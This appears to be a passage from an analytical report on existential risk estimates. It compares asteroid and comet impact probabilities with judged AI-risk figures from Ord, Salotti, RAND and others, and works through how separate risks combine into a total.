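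Surveys have been much less useful for comets, which spend most of their time too far away to see. Newberry reports that Ord thinks comets are about as likely as the remaining asteroids to cause a catastrophic impact this century, which adds another 1 in 120,000 to the risk.

### Why Ord and Salotti differ

Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids and comets over the next century at 1 in 1,000,000. Salotti gives a much lower figure, 1 in 300 million. The two figures mostly concern objects of different sizes.

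Salotti wanted an impact that would leave no safe place on Earth, and chose an object 100 km wide. At 30 km a second it would carry enough energy to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. After a 10 km impact, by contrast, Salotti thinks that some places would remain safe. One crater-counting model and an extrapolation from near-Earth asteroids both give about 0.03 impacts by 100 km objects per billion years, although another crater model gives 0.37. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so 0.03 works out at about 1 in 330 million per century. (Salotti's summary table has 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is ten times higher and looks like a slip.)

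Ord and Salotti agree closely about how often asteroids strike. Ord's long-run estimate for objects of 10 km or more is 1 in 1.5 million per century. By Salotti's formula, 100 km objects are 226 times rarer than those of 10 km, which gives 1 in 339 million, almost the same as the figure from the craters. They therefore disagree about *k*, and in particular about how big an object has to be before it could end humanity.

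The table shows how much this matters.

| Smallest object assumed to end humanity | Long-run chance per century | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 60,000, including comets |
| 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million, asteroids only |
| 100 km | 1 in 330 million | About 1 in 450 billion, comets only |

The last entry is Salotti's actual estimate for extinction in the next hundred years, and it is far lower than the one people quote. The widest near-Earth asteroid is only 35 km across, and a larger one would usually take millions of years to drift into a dangerous orbit. That leaves giant comets. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them cross the Earth's orbit, that each returns roughly every 165,000 years, and that each visit has a 2.4 in a billion chance of ending in a collision. Over a century,

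$$1.5 \times (2.4 \times 10^{-9}) \times \frac{100}{165{,}000} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-12}$$

The 1 in 300 million figure is a long-run average, while Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 is for the coming century and accounts for what the surveys have found. When both estimates are for the coming century, they differ by a factor of about 450,000 rather than about 300. Salotti says the results could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, which is far too little to close this gap.

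Ord's figure must come mainly from objects smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs. Even if any asteroid of 10 km or more that hit Earth were certain to end humanity, such asteroids would account for less than 1% of his total. The rest must come from comets and from asteroids of 1–10 km, which together have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting. For this to produce Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000, *k* must average about 6%.

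That looks rather high. NASA estimated in 1992 that an impact in this range might kill a quarter of humanity, a global catastrophe that would still leave billions of survivors. Most such impacts would also be near the small end of the range, since objects over 5 km strike about a twelfth as often as objects over 1 km. If objects under 5 km never caused an existential catastrophe, larger ones would have to do so about 70% of the time for the estimate to hold. In Ord's defence, he was aiming only for the right order of magnitude, comets tend to be larger than asteroids, and he counts a permanent collapse as well as extinction.

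There is no consensus that even the impact of a 10 km asteroid would kill everyone. People live in many different environments and have technology that might help them survive the years of darkness and cold. Newberry assumes only that the chance of extinction from such an impact is at least 1%. If it is exactly 1%, the extinction risk from asteroids of that size is 1 in 15 billion this century. The uncertainty is about crops, climate and how survivors would behave, so more telescopes can't resolve it.

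### A check from humanity's survival so far

An estimate that adds up separate dangers can miss one that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall avoid this problem by asking how high the rate of human extinction from all natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years.

Suppose that the probability of extinction in any one year is a small constant, *μ*. As in the earlier conversion between annual and total risk, the probability of surviving *t* years is

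$$(1-\mu)^t \approx e^{-\mu t}$$

If *μ* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be $e^{-20}$, or about 1 in 500 million. A rate that high is therefore very hard to believe. To turn this into a bound, choose a probability *L* below which survival would have been too lucky, set $e^{-\mu t} = L$, and solve for *μ*:

$$\mu = \frac{\ln(1/L)}{t}$$

If *L* is 10%, the numerator is 2.3 and the bound is about 1 in 87,000 per year. If *L* is one in a million, the bound is about 1 in 14,000 per year. Counting from the beginning of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the bound for an *L* of 10% to 1 in 870,000 per year.

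The 10% is the chance that humanity would have lasted this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the true rate is higher. That chance would also depend on how plausible higher rates seemed beforehand.

The bound of 1 in 87,000 per year comes to about 1 in 870 per century, and the tighter bound comes to about 1 in 8,700. Ord's total for all natural risks, 1 in 10,000, is just below the tighter bound. Ord's and Salotti's estimates for asteroids are both far below these bounds, so this method can't determine which is right. The bounds do rule out a combined risk anywhere near 1 in 10 per century from asteroids, supervolcanoes and any unnoticed natural dangers.

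### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Anyone who counts the years since the first humans must belong to a species that hasn't died out. If a species needs about 200,000 years to learn to date fossils, everyone who makes this calculation will find a long record of survival, even if extinction had been likely all along and their ancestors had been lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a long record is still informative if science could have arrived early. In their simplest model, extinction and the ability to study the past both arrive at random. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million, nearly every species dies out before it develops science, but the few that develop it take only about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would look back on a short history, so people with a 200,000-year history are unlikely to face such a high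 extinction rate. In this model, the correction changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to arrive.

The reply doesn't work if science always takes a fixed time, *τ*, to develop. Every observer would then have survived for at least *τ* years, so only the years after that would be evidence, and the likelihood would become $e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$. If science took exactly 195,000 years, the 10% bound would depend only on the remaining 5,000 years and would weaken to about 1 in 2,200 a year.

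Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. Someone who thinks humanity survived odds of 1 in 500 million against it should also allow for the chance that science came early, unless they think that was even less likely. They also point to art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only modest support, since making art takes far less scientific knowledge than dating fossils.

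Other species provide better evidence, because most of them could have died out without preventing anyone from doing the calculation. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. That is well below the 200,000-year bounds. Lunar craters have a similar advantage, because the asteroids that made them killed nobody on Earth.

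### Why the bound does not cover superintelligence

The bound applies only to dangers that our ancestors faced at today's rate or higher. For a danger that has existed for *t* years, the 10% bound is 2.3 divided by *t*. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which rules out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year. For superintelligence *t* is zero, so there is no bound, and humanity's history is equally compatible with a 0.01% and a 99% chance that the first superintelligence would destroy it.

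Humanity's survival so far therefore doesn't show that AI is probably safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly exclude new technologies from their result, and they use nuclear war to show how easily the risk from one could exceed their bound. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound.

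### Deflection and its misuse

Finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth would be much more useful if people could deflect it. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at about 14,000 miles an hour and changed its course. ESA's Hera spacecraft has since arrived to inspect the damage. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* describes what Hera found in November 2026, and a later image in ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* shows that the collision flattened the entire side of Dimorphos that faces Didymos.

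A small push can deflect an asteroid if it comes early enough. Ignoring the details of the orbit, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts its position by about 3,000 km in ten years and by roughly the radius of the Earth in twenty. Torbet (2026) writes in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* that with enough time, an intervention like DART could deflect even a very large asteroid. But a 10 km asteroid has about a thousand times the mass of a 1 km one, so the same impact changes its speed by only a thousandth as much.

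A working defence also requires more than one successful test. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no way to deflect the many city-destroying asteroids that nobody was tracking. Scientific American describes a calculation by the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen that six months' warning and an arsenal of nuclear penetrators would be enough to break an asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs into harmless pieces, though nobody has tried this.

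Deflecting one of Salotti's 100 km objects looks almost hopeless, since it would take at least ten million nuclear explosions, even on optimistic assumptions. Salotti still rates the extinction risk from giant asteroids as negligible, because centuries of warning would give people time to settle on Mars. This assumes a lot about how humanity would respond, and the argument doesn't apply to giant comets, which would give at most about six years' warning.

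In the 1990s, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a different objection, that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so a government or group that wanted to cause an impact would have many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro feared that building the technology too early could create a bigger danger than the one it removed.

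The figures above give a rough test of this. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid of 1–10 km will hit Earth this century is about 1 in 120,000. Even a perfect defence against those asteroids would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally destructive deliberate impact by more than that. This is a very low threshold for a technology that might exist for a hundred years.

On the other side, aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than making it miss. The attacker would need to hit a small target, probably after years of work that other countries could see and try to reverse. Few people seem likely to want to, since a large impact would devastate the attacker's own country too. But these are judgements about human motives, and we can't use crater counts to determine whether the chance is above or below 1 in 120,000.

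Steering an asteroid can also go wrong by accident. Salotti warns that a small push to a giant asteroid long before a close approach might turn out years later to have made an impact more likely, because nobody could predict the asteroid's path accurately enough.

Ord's suggested compromise, as summarised on the EA Forum, is to research deflection, but perhaps only by methods that nobody could use as weapons, such as those that can't steer an asteroid accurately. Breaking an asteroid into pieces might avoid the steering problem, but it would require keeping nuclear weapons ready for launch into space. Searching for asteroids carries much less risk of misuse as a weapon and has already produced nearly all of the reduction in the estimates.

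## Whether a judged probability can be compared with a measured one

Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets this century at 1 in 1,000,000 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, which would make AI 100,000 times as dangerous. The asteroid figure draws on astronomers' counts of craters and tracking of thousands of orbits, while the AI figure is Ord's judgment after studying the arguments. Critics say that listing both numbers in one column will lead readers to give the AI figure a level of trust that only the asteroid figure deserves.

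### The case against putting them in one table

Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, illustrates the objection with weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in six of the days for which they forecast a 1 in 6 chance. Nobody can make this check for extinction, which would happen at most once. Stern, a data scientist, therefore sees no reason to think that Ord's values are calibrated, though they can still rank the risks by how likely Ord considers them. Stern would rank AI much lower. Stern also suspects that "1 in 6" works well in public because people might ignore 1 in 100, while 1 in 3 might make them panic or stop listening.

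Shendruk more bluntly calls a personal estimate of AI doom "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view a survey doesn't help, because averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Shendruk also points out that the researchers who surveyed thousands of AI experts admitted that such experts had not been accurate forecasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that governments have to prioritise and don't spend much time worrying about an alien invasion, for which someone could presumably also collect expert probabilities.

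Thorstad thinks the errors mostly overstate the risk. Thorstad's series *Exaggerating the risks* criticises leading estimates for climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, including Carlsmith's estimate for AI. Thorstad generally objects that claims of high near-term risk start out implausible and so need strong evidence, and that their supporters haven't supplied it.

It is also unclear whose opinion should count, because an AI researcher may know a lot about what the next model will be able to do but no more than anyone else about the other things the risk depends on. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. The risk of an AI designing a virus that kills everyone would depend on facts about viruses and public health that AI researchers have not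 established. The risk of an AI dominating humanity would depend heavily on whether people could sabotage its supplies of energy and components.

The same is true of astronomers, though, which weakens the contrast. They can measure impact rates, but not the chance that an impact would end humanity. Stern says Salotti's 1 in 300 million comes from something close to a proper frequency calculation, but even that figure depends on a judgement about how big a fatal object would have to be.

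### Why people need a number anyway

The usual reply to the critics is that people have to act before they have good statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so risk managers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities from experts.

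A decision about whether to reduce a risk relies on a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a country of 100 million people could halve its risk of being wiped out by AI for $10 billion, and its government normally values a life at $10 million. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 50,000. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the programme as too expensive is treating the risk as lower than that, and stating this assumption would let others question it.

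Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that when analysts can't quantify the probability of a catastrophe, leaving it out can seriously skew a comparison of costs and benefits. Analysts can easily end up treating an unquantified risk as zero.

A judged probability can also be wrong in ways that other people can find. Someone who puts AI takeover at 10% and extinction caused by AI takeover at 15% has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI. Evidence should also move the figure by a definite amount. If an observation is three times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, someone who starts at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone who starts at 50% should move to 75%.

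But this example also shows that much of the objection still holds, because the two people have followed the rules perfectly and still disagree enormously. To bring the first person up to 50%, the observation would have to be 99 times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. There is enough evidence about asteroid impact rates to outweigh most starting opinions, but not enough evidence about AI to do the same.

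Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest case, every century carries the same risk *r*, and humanity can expect to survive $(1-r)/r$ more centuries. That is 5 centuries if *r* is 1 in 6, and 999 if it is 1 in 1,000. Making this century perfectly safe adds exactly one century to either figure, because eliminating a higher risk improves the odds of survival more but protects a shorter expected future. The result changes if the risk falls sharply after this century, so someone who cites 1 in 6 as a reason for urgency also needs an argument that the danger will pass.

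### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound, with ¬*A* meaning that it isn't. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + (1 - P(A))\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

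If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the expert's figure of one in a billion. If the disaster does happen, the expert's argument was almost certainly flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a model of biomedical publishing, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Flaws can enter through the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory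 but left reactions in one type of lithium out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe because two pieces of software used different units.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that survivors would see an intact planet whether or not such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake was harmless. But the original argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance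 that something was wrong. That is more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

The table applies the formula to Ord's two figures. The inputs in the middle columns are only illustrations.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
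| Asteroids, 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| AI, 10% | 1% | 50% | 10.4% |
| AI, 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| AI, 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

For asteroids, a small chance of error can easily matter more than the estimate. In the second row it accounts for 91% of the overall risk. Correcting for it also nearly always raises the figure, because an estimate of one in a million has so little room to fall. For AI, a 1% chance of error hardly matters, but nobody should be 99% sure of an argument about superintelligence. With an even chance that the argument is unsound, the estimate can nearly halve or triple. The direction depends on what we should expect if the argument fails. The risk is probably lower than 10% if the mistake was to assume that machines will seek power, and it is higher if the mistake was to assume that people would notice in time.

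Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument can reduce the room for error, as it does for asteroids. Even if everything astronomers believe about orbits were wrong, humanity's survival so far would still bound the risk at about 1 in 870 per century. Using that bound in the third column, as the risk if the asteroid argument is unsound, and assuming a 1% chance that it is unsound, gives an overall extinction risk of about 1 in 80,000. No such record exists for superintelligence, so the third column could contain almost any value.

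The formula is meant for a number calculated from an argument, such as the product of Carlsmith's six steps, so it needs some care with judged estimates. If Ord's 10% is his belief after considering everything, it should already include his doubts about the argument, and applying the formula would count them twice. He may have allowed for error in the asteroid figure too, which would help explain why it is higher than the impact rates seem to justify.

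The correction can be just as awkward for people who think AI is safe. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's questions multiply to a risk of 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, by 2070, which is below Ord's figure for asteroids this century. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is unsound, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 500 times as high. Thorstad could reply that the original answers already allow for such mistakes, but that would require extraordinary confidence about a technology with no track record, and it is hard to see what would justify it.

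### Which methods deserve more trust

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. So the critics were right, at least in 2020, that the AI numbers come at least partly from opinion. But the review doesn't support simply preferring counting to opinion.

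Beard and colleagues rated ten methods by how well they use evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, how easy they are for a small research group to use, and how useful the results are. These are six of them:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events, and other simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
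| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Extrapolation from past events did worse on rigour than a survey of experts, a surprising result that is explained by how people have used it. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the danger that influenza research would cause a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Each group had to decide which past accidents were relevant, even though the steps looked objective. Asteroid researchers can also draw on detailed astronomical models, which belong in the table's second row. These models are a better reason to trust their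 impact rates than the fact that they rely on counts.

For AI, Beard and colleagues wanted fewer loose surveys and more structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and answer again. The 2022 forecasting tournament later used a similar process at much greater expense, and hardly anyone changed their mind. A structured process can still be useful, because it can reveal how uncertain people are and why, even when it can't make them agree.

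Seth Baum, who helped draw the fault tree for superintelligence, replied in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His main criticism is that most of the studies in the review never estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe at all. They estimated the probability of an event, such as a nuclear war, without estimating the chance that it would be severe enough to count. For each type of event, the risk is

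$$P(\text{existential catastrophe}) = P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{severe enough} \mid \text{event})$$

and the second factor requires research on what would happen to the survivors.

Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results were the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues, in a reply that the EA Forum quotes under *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, accepted this but said that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Many don't take even easy steps, such as explaining their reasoning or saying how unsure they are.

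Baum's last point is that a number may not be necessary. A measure that would reduce a risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. This is true, but measures with no downside are rare. A long pause in AI development, for example, would delay any benefits along with the dangers, so whether it is worth taking depends a good deal on the size of the risk.

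### How RAND treated AI beside five other hazards

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND carried out the assessment. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six hazards and deliberately avoided ranking them by probability.

| Hazard | What RAND said about likelihood | What RAND said about the evidence |
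|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide strikes roughly every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they happen, less about their global effects |
| Pandemics | No figure; human activity is making them more likely | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
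| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term forecasts, less certainty about later decades |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard, covering how it would unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They gave two reasons for not comparing the hazards mainly by probability. For several hazards there was so little evidence that they would have had low confidence in a probability from any source, including a careful survey of experts. The hazards also arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

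They thought that only asteroids and supervolcanoes were understood well enough to conclude that a global catastrophe was very unlikely. Even there, the figures in the table are for events. One supereruption every 15,000 years implies a 0.67% chance per century, while Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanoes at 0.01%. Anyone who accepts both numbers must think that only about one supereruption in 67 would be an existential catastrophe. This is Baum's missing factor, and it is a judgement. (At RAND's rate, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 13 supereruptions, so it is at least a reasonable one.)

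Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI takeover over a period such as 100 years "unknowable". They said there was "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and described the scenarios as thought exercises. That description was defensible in 2024 but is harder to defend after the Claude break-ins of 2026, although those fell far short of a takeover.

RAND's caution avoids false precision, but its assessment still contains judgements of probability. Willis and colleagues wrote that AI was about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans were to cause one, "which seems high as it is". They also listed the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, while saying that its size was too uncertain to determine. Readers can't tell whether "high" means 5% or 50%, so they can't tell whether they disagree. Worse, a hurried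 official might read "no compelling evidence" as "very unlikely", although Willis and colleagues warn, in a footnote about how catastrophes unfold, that low confidence doesn't mean low probability.

### What a fairer table would show

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Beard and colleagues cite as a good example, uses one set of words for how likely something is and another for how confident its scientists are. An existential risk table could do the same by giving a range, the kind of evidence behind it, and how much that range might change. The table below uses figures from earlier in the report. They cover slightly different periods and outcomes, and the last column is a rough judgement.

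| Source of risk | Estimates | Evidence | How far new evidence could move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | From almost zero to 1 in 60,000 this century | Measured impact rates, judgement about survival | Very little, unless astronomers find an object on course to hit |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 (Ord) | Measured eruption rates, judgement about survival | Perhaps tenfold up, much further down |
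| Nuclear war | 0.1% (Ord) to 1% (2008 survey) | Known weapons effects, disputed climate models, judgement about politics | Several-fold either way, and quickly if arsenals grow |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% (2008 survey) to 3% (Ord) | Some biology, mostly judgement | Perhaps tenfold either way |
| AI | From 0.00002% (Thorstad) to 77% (Soares) by 2070 | Arguments, opinions and a few incidents | Almost anywhere |

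The narrow ranges for nuclear war and pandemics come from using only two estimates for each, so they aren't a sign of precision.

The range for asteroids is wider than the range for AI, measured as the highest figure divided by the lowest. Salotti's calculation for the coming century gives 1 in 450 billion, more than 7 million times below the top of the range, while Soares's figure for AI is about 4 million times Thorstad's. Counting craters has set a low upper limit on the existential risk from asteroids, but it has not determined that risk to within even a factor of a thousand. The top figure, 1 in 60,000, is the risk if every impact by an object over a kilometre wide would end humanity.

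An upper limit on the risk from asteroids is enough for a useful comparison with AI. If that limit is 1 in 60,000, somebody who puts the risk from AI at only 0.1% can say it is at least 60 times the risk from asteroids without knowing either number precisely. To rank asteroids higher, they would have to put AI below that limit, and most of the sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't go nearly that low. But nobody has a precise figure for either risk, so nobody can say that AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids.

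## Combining the separate risks into a total, and the share due to AI

The entries in Ord's table add up to 19.0%, but his total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Some of the gap comes from rounding. The rest depends on how we interpret AI's 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, since something else might cause one first.

### What an entry could mean

If a supervolcano ended humanity in 2050, but AI would otherwise have done so in 2080, should that future count towards the supervolcano entry, the AI entry or both?

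If each entry is a first-cause probability, meaning the chance that its cause brings about the first existential catastrophe, this future counts only towards supervolcanoes. Since only one cause can come first, no future counts twice, and the total is the sum of the entries. Fodor (2020) reads Ord's table this way in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, with AI contributing about 10 of the total's 17 percentage points and engineered pandemics about 3.

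An entry could also be the chance that its cause would bring about an existential catastrophe if none of the others did. Call this a standalone probability. The future with the volcano now counts towards both rows, so adding them would count it twice. Large numbers make the problem obvious, since someone who gives AI a standalone probability of 80% and engineered pandemics 60% can't put the total at 140%. If the risks are independent, meaning that whether one would strike tells us nothing about the others, the formula for an OR gate extends to the whole list, and the total is

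$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

For the two large risks, this gives a total risk of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 92%. For Ord's rows, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is 0.9 for AI times 0.967 for engineered pandemics, and so on down the table. The product is about 0.822, so the total risk is about 17.8%.

The two rules give similar totals because most of the entries are small. For any two independent risks, the totals differ by the product of the entries, which is only a third of a percentage point for AI and engineered pandemics. Ord's published total of 1 in 6 fits the standalone reading slightly better, since 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, while 19.0% is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5. This is weak evidence about what he meant because the numbers are so coarse.

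Converting between standalone and first-cause probabilities requires an assumption about timing. If the risks are independent and each stays constant over the century, a standalone probability of 10% for AI becomes a first-cause probability of about 9.6%. The 0.4-point difference is the probability that AI would have caused an existential catastrophe but something else caused one first. The difference would be smaller if most of the risk from AI fell in the next twenty years, because there would be less time for another catastrophe to happen first.

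### When the risks are linked

Ord doesn't think the risks are independent. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". For example, governments that handle dangerous biology badly might also handle AI badly.

Positive correlation lowers the total if the standalone entries stay the same. It gathers the catastrophes into the same unlucky futures, which leaves more futures with no catastrophe at all. Even someone who knows nothing about the correlations can put limits on the total:

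$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

The total risk is at least as large as the largest single risk, and equals it if the smaller risks would strike only in futures where the largest one would too. The total is at most the sum of the individual risks, which it reaches if no two would ever strike in the same future. For Ord's estimates, the total must be between 10% and 19.0%.

Ord suggests testing how much correlation matters by assuming first that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, then that they are fully anti-correlated. Applied to his own table, the test gives these totals:

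| Assumption | Total | Total without AI | Total without engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.8% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| Fully correlated | 10.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Never in the same future | 19.0% | 9.0% | 15.7% |

Removing AI risk lowers the total by between 6.7 and 10 percentage points, which looks like a large gain under any of these assumptions. Removing the risk from engineered pandemics lowers the total by about 3 points if the risks are independent or never coincide. If they are fully correlated, it doesn't lower the total, because AI would still destroy humanity in every future where a pandemic would have.

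The test misses the case where the other risks strike only in futures where AI would strike too, and no two of those other risks strike in the same future. The total is then 10%, and removing AI lowers it only to 9.0%, because another risk would strike in nearly every future that AI would have ended. It's hard to see why the real risks would follow this pattern, but it shows that removing the risk with the largest entry wouldn't necessarily lower the total much.

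The limits are also useful for catching mistakes. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) used Metaculus forecasts that implied a 7.2% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of humanity this century, but only a 4.2% chance that anything would. Those figures can't both be right, however the risks are correlated. The forecasts came from several separate questions, so perhaps no individual forecaster believed both numbers.

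In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%, but the medians for the separate causes add up to only 16.6%. This sum leaves out nuclear war, which the survey already counts under war. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, at least 2.4 points must come from causes that weren't on the list.

The upper limit assumes that every catastrophe belongs to at least one row. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, points out that other animals often die out from several causes, and suggests that humanity might too. For example, a nuclear war might shrink the population and a pandemic might then kill the survivors. If neither would have been enough alone, neither standalone probability includes this outcome, so the true total can be higher than the sum. Ord's table has no row for such combinations, unless the "unforeseen" row is meant to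 cover them.

### Removing one entry at a time

The next table removes each of several rows from Ord's table, treating the entries as standalone probabilities of independent risks.

| Row removed | New total | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 8.7% | 9.1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 15.0% | 2.8 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 15.0% | 2.8 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 16.2% | 1.7 |
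| Nuclear war | 17.8% | 0.08 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 17.8% | 0.008 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 17.8% | 0.00008 |

Leaving AI out of the calculation roughly halves the total. Asteroids and comets add only about 0.8 in a million, far too little to show in a rounded percentage. Even if Ord's asteroid figure were a hundred times too low, the corrected total would be 17.8% or 17.9%.

Uncertainty about AI therefore affects the total far more than uncertainty about nearly everything else. If the AI estimate varies across Ord's own range, a factor of 3 either way, and the other estimates stay fixed, the total ranges from 12% to 36%. Using Fodor's 0.05% for AI instead would give a total of 8.8%, and using Buck Shlegeris's 50% would give 54%, about six times as much.

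The non-AI part of the total is also less solid than it looks. About 59% of it comes from the catch-all "unforeseen" and "other" rows. Aird was surprised by how high these two rows were, and notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord considers them about 33 and 20 times as large as the risk from nuclear war. If both were zero, AI's share of the sum would rise from 53% to 73% with no change to the estimate for AI.

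### What a reduction is worth when other risks are high

The product rule implies that the value of making one threat less likely depends on the others. Write the chance of surviving everything as

$$S = (1 - p_k) \times \prod_{i \ne k} (1 - p_i)$$

where *k* is the risk that somebody is working on. If they cut $p_k$ by an amount *d*, the first factor rises by *d* and the rest of the expression stays the same. The chance of survival therefore rises by

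$$\Delta S = d \times \prod_{i \ne k} (1 - p_i)$$

In other words, preventing a catastrophe saves humanity only in the futures where nothing else would have destroyed it.

A perfect asteroid defence would remove the whole of Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 risk from asteroids. If the risk from AI is 10% and the other risks are also as Ord estimates, the defence raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.82 in a million. If the risk from AI is 90%, it raises that chance by only 0.09 in a million, because the chance of surviving AI falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Somebody who puts the risk from AI at 90% should therefore value asteroid defence one-ninth as much as Ord does, even if they agree with him about asteroids.

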